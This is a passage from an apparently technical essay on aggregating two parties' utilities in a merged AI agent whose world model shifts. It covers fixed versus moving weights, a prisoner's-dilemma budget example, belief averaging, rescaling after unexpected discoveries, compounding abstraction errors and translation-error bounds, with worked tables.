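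Fixed weights also make it irrelevant when the parties make their plans, which is another advantage. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves that a Pareto-optimal rule must maximise a weighted sum of utilities if it satisfies a linearity condition, meaning that it gives the same expected utilities whether people apply it before or after the uncertainty resolves.

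A rule that always gives the parties equal utility fails this test. If the agent applies it after the discovery, each party gets 8.16 under the cheap reading and 5.77 under the strict one, an average of 6.97. If the parties apply it in advance to their expected utilities, each expects 7.38. Myerson also considers a weaker condition, under which nobody may lose by planning ahead. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy that condition along with Pareto optimality and a requirement that dropping unchosen options never changes the choice.

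### Budgets that miss a joint gain

Fixed shares can also waste resources. Suppose the agent discovers an ore that yields 0.8 tonnes of jade and 0.8 tonnes of gold per unit of resources. If it spends all 100 units on the ore, each party gets 80 tonnes and a utility of 8.94, compared with 7.07 from mining jade and gold separately. But if the agent uses each party's budget only for that party's benefit, it will never mine the ore:

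| | B's budget goes to gold | B's budget goes to ore |
|---|---|---|
| A's budget goes to jade | A 50 tonnes, B 50 tonnes | A 90 tonnes, B 40 tonnes |
| A's budget goes to ore | A 40 tonnes, B 90 tonnes | A 80 tonnes, B 80 tonnes |

A gets 10 more tonnes if its own budget goes to jade, whatever happens to B's budget. The same holds for B with gold, so each ends up with 50 tonnes. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, although both would gain if both cooperated. It arises with any ore that yields between 0.5 and 1 tonne of each product per unit.

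The parties could let the agent pool their budgets whenever both would gain, but it would then have to choose among several improvements. For example, spending 90 units on ore and 10 on jade would give A 82 tonnes and B 72, which is also better for both than 50. The parties would need weights to settle the choice, and they would have to trust the agent's readings of their goals to know that both had gained.

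A weighted sum with positive weights avoids this problem, because any change that helps one party and harms nobody raises the sum. However, this only guarantees that the agent wastes nothing according to the utility functions it uses. If a shared map doesn't distinguish seeds from rind, the agent can still give the arborist the wrong half of the orange, and an agent that uses a party's own model may spend resources on phlogiston. The agent can rule out waste by using the reading each party would have chosen, but only if it predicts that reading correctly.

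### When the parties' beliefs differ

The calculations for jade assume that A and B agree on how likely each reading is. If they disagree, fixed weights may not give them the best deal by their own beliefs, which is why Critch and Russell let the weights change.

In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) keeps the weights fixed and restricts unanimity instead. An example shows why. One person is 90% sure that the first of two possible states holds, and another is 90% sure that the second does. They can choose a gamble that gives outcome *a* in the first state and *b* in the second, or a guaranteed outcome *c*.

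| | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Expected value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second person | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The first person is indifferent and the second prefers the gamble, so the usual Pareto condition favours the gamble. But both would prefer c if they shared any belief that gave the first state a probability between 20% and 90%.

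Brandl therefore applies a monotonicity condition only to choices where the relevant beliefs agree on how likely each outcome is. Together with five other conditions, this leaves a single rule, which averages people's beliefs and adds up their utilities after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1. The theorem covers groups of at least three, but two parties could also use the rule. In Alice and Bob's cake example, the average belief gives red and green equal chances, so the robot splits the cake. Each gets 20, although each expected 27 from the bet.

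Parties with different ontologies may be unable to use this rule, because it requires both to assign probabilities to the same events. Averaging beliefs about phlogiston and oxygen, for example, would first require a translation between the two theories. Critch and Russell assume only that the parties share actions and observations.

### Discoveries better or worse than anything known

A shift can also reveal outcomes outside the range the parties had in mind. Peitler and Schlag prove that no general rule for combining preferences can meet five conditions at once. The group must maximise expected utility, respect unanimous preferences and treat its members alike. Its ranking of the available options must depend only on its members' preferences among those options, and removing an option must not change how the group ranks the rest.

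Peitler and Schlag think the last two demands are too strict. They borrow an example in which four of five children prefer option x to option y. Under x, the four get 1,001 toys each and the fifth child dies. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. A planner who knows only how each child ranks x and y sees a four-to-one majority for x. To learn how little the extra toy matters, the planner has to compare it with other possibilities, such as one of the four dying.

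The impossibility disappears if either demand applies only to "comparable" options. A new option is comparable if each party finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the old ones, though the lottery can differ between parties. For example, if A values jade at 1 and getting nothing at 0, a mineral worth 0.7 is as good to A as a 70% chance of jade. If B also finds the mineral exactly as good as some lottery over the old options, adding it leaves the ranking of those options unchanged.

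A mineral worth 2 to A would be better than any lottery over jade and nothing. Peitler and Schlag's rules both set a party's best outcome to 1, so the value of jade would fall to 0.5. With square-root utilities and equal starting weights, A's share of ordinary mining would fall from 50 units to 20. A would lose just as much if the agent instead discovered an outcome as far below nothing as jade is above it.

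Under the rule that counts every possible outcome, A could lose most of its share because the agent learned of a wonderful outcome that the agent could never provide. Parties with unequal weights can drop the demand for equal treatment and multiply the rescaled utilities by any fixed positive weights.

The group's ranking can therefore change even if the parties' own attitudes do not. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that a key axiom of reverse Bayesianism keeps people's attitudes to risk unchanged as their awareness grows. This axiom preserves A's ranking of gambles between jade and nothing, but not how much A's preferences count relative to B's.

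The parties could prevent rescaling by fixing the scale on the options they knew when they signed. This would violate the requirement that only available options matter, because an option that no longer existed could still set the scale. A party that had been indifferent among all those options would also have no scale. De Blanc's shared map instead avoids rescaling by treating each new state as a lottery over old states, the same for all parties, which makes every new state comparable.

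An agent can also discover a new way to randomise. An axiom in *Rational Bargaining* (2026) requires that if an allocation is optimal without lotteries, it stays optimal when lotteries become available. A weighted sum satisfies this axiom because a lottery is never worth more than its best possible outcome. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, violates it. Suppose the agent can give everything to either party, for gains of 1 and 0, or give each party 0.4. The Nash solution picks 0.4 each, but once the parties can use a fair coin, it switches to a toss for everything, which gives each party an expected gain of 0.5.

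### Several shifts in a row

De Blanc's method does not guarantee that two translations in a row will match a single direct one. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that the total error can be much larger than the sum of the errors at each step. They start with a model of a room whose temperature depends on two air conditioners, then remove the effect of one air conditioner, then the other. With both at the highest setting, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also uses, is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 between the first model and the last. The first model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest point on the scale, and the last gives 0.01%. They also construct cases where both steps have tiny errors but the total error is as large as one likes.

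They propose a different measure, under which the error of a chain is never greater than the sum of its steps' errors. In the same example, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the chain has an error of 0.37.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 30 ways of judging whether a simple model validly describes a detailed one, testing them on ten simulated systems. Only measures based on interventions were reliable, and only if they included interventions on the parts that the simple model leaves out. A merged agent would probably need to experiment before trusting a new map, because two models can make the same predictions about undisturbed events for different reasons.

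Rischel and Weichwald's bound limits how far errors can grow, but the result may still depend on which models the agent passes through along the way. The agent can prevent this if it keeps its original model and the parties' original goals, translates directly from them after every shift, and has a fixed way to choose among equally good maps. But the latest model may look very little like the first, which makes a good map between them harder to find.

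The route matters less for two of the other rules. With moving weights, Bayes' rule gives the same result whether the agent updates after every observation or once at the end. A fixed division stays the same as long as its units keep their meaning. But the reading a party would have chosen may depend on how it came to understand the change, as Ngo's two deontologists illustrate.

Protecting the parties against losses can make the order of discoveries matter again. Suppose the agent maximises the sum of the parties' utilities but never lets a discovery leave either party worse off. One discovery cuts the resources needed for jade to a quarter, and another cuts those needed for gold to half.

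| Order of discoveries | A's final utility | B's final utility |
|---|---|---|
| Jade first, then gold | 16.33 | 8.16 |
| Gold first, then jade | 14.14 | 10 |

If gold becomes cheaper first, B's utility rises to 10, and the guarantee then protects that gain. B has no such gain to protect if jade becomes cheaper first.

One option is to give the parties gains in a fixed ratio. According to *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism*, Ehud Kalai characterised these "proportional" solutions in 1977 using a condition on negotiating in stages. With equal gains, each party in the example ends up with 11.55 whichever discovery comes first, and neither discovery makes anyone worse off. However, the total is lower, at 23.09 instead of 24.49. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) shows that proportional solutions also suit parties who know that their options may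 expand. They can agree on an interim improvement that does not affect the final outcome, so a merged agent would not have to stay inactive while it investigated jade.

### Small errors in translation

Even a good map will be slightly wrong. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, studies a group that sometimes violates unanimous preferences, but never by more than ε. That is, if every member likes x at least as much as y, the group's utility for x is at most ε below its utility for y. Nascimento proves that the group's utility function is then within ε/2 of some weighted sum of its members' utilities.

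This is reassuring about the form of the compromise but not its terms, because the theorem does not specify the weights in the sum. If a faulty translation changed the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.99 and 0.01, the agent would still respect every unanimous preference, so ε would be zero. A version of the theorem that guarantees positive weights offers little more protection. In one of Nascimento's examples, the group's utility function is identical to the first member's, yet it still counts as approximately utilitarian with a tiny positive weight for the second.

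If the parties know how large the errors can be, a direct calculation tells them more. Suppose the translated utilities differ from the correct ones by at most δ_A for A and δ_B for B. The weighted sum is then wrong by at most:

δ = w_A · δ_A + w_B · δ_B

The option the agent picks has a true sum at most 2δ below the best available, since the agent may overrate its choice by δ and underrate the best option by δ. This bound uses the original weights, but it limits only the loss in the total. One party may lose far more while the other gains. Suppose the translation overstates A's utility by 1% and the weights are equal:

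| Each party's utility, where x is the tonnage | Resources spent on A's goal |
|---|---|
| √x | 50.5 |
| x^0.9 | 52.5 |
| x^0.99 | 73.0 |
| x | 100 |

In the last case, the error doesn't reduce the true sum the agent achieves, because every division of the resources has the same total, but B still loses everything. Small errors are therefore safe for both parties only if returns diminish fast enough.

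### Which standards can hold together

| Standard | Shared map | Own models, moving weights | Fixed division | Reading each party would have chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Yes | No | No | Only on an agreed scale |
| Same shares | Only in special cases | No | Yes | Only in special cases |
| Acceptable terms | With suitable weights and shared beliefs | With suitable starting weights, by each party's own beliefs | Yes, but both could often expect more | With suitable weights, if neither party can exaggerate |
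| No waste | Only if the map captures what the parties want | No | No | If the agent predicts correctly |
| Same result by any route | If the agent translates from its original ontology | Yes | While the units keep their meaning | Not guaranteed |

No rule can always keep both weights and shares, because in the jade example it must give up one of them. The ore example likewise rules out any rule that always keeps separate budgets and never wastes resources. Theorems about groups also show that if the parties' beliefs differ enough, an agent with a single set of beliefs cannot both keep positive weights for everyone and respect all their unanimous preferences.

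None of these results excludes a rule that meets the other four standards and lets the shares change. A weighted sum is such a rule if the parties agree on how likely the possible shifts are, the agent finds the reading each party would have wanted, the parties have fixed a scale that covers new outcomes, and the agent always translates from the original goals. No one has proved whether any rule can meet those four standards under weaker assumptions.

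All five standards can be met at once if both parties also have logarithmic utilities and the shifts change only how many resources each goal needs. The merged agent then divides its resources in the same proportions after every discovery. A treaty with those shares would give the parties the same results, so the only advantage of merging would be to avoid the work of bargaining and monitoring each other.
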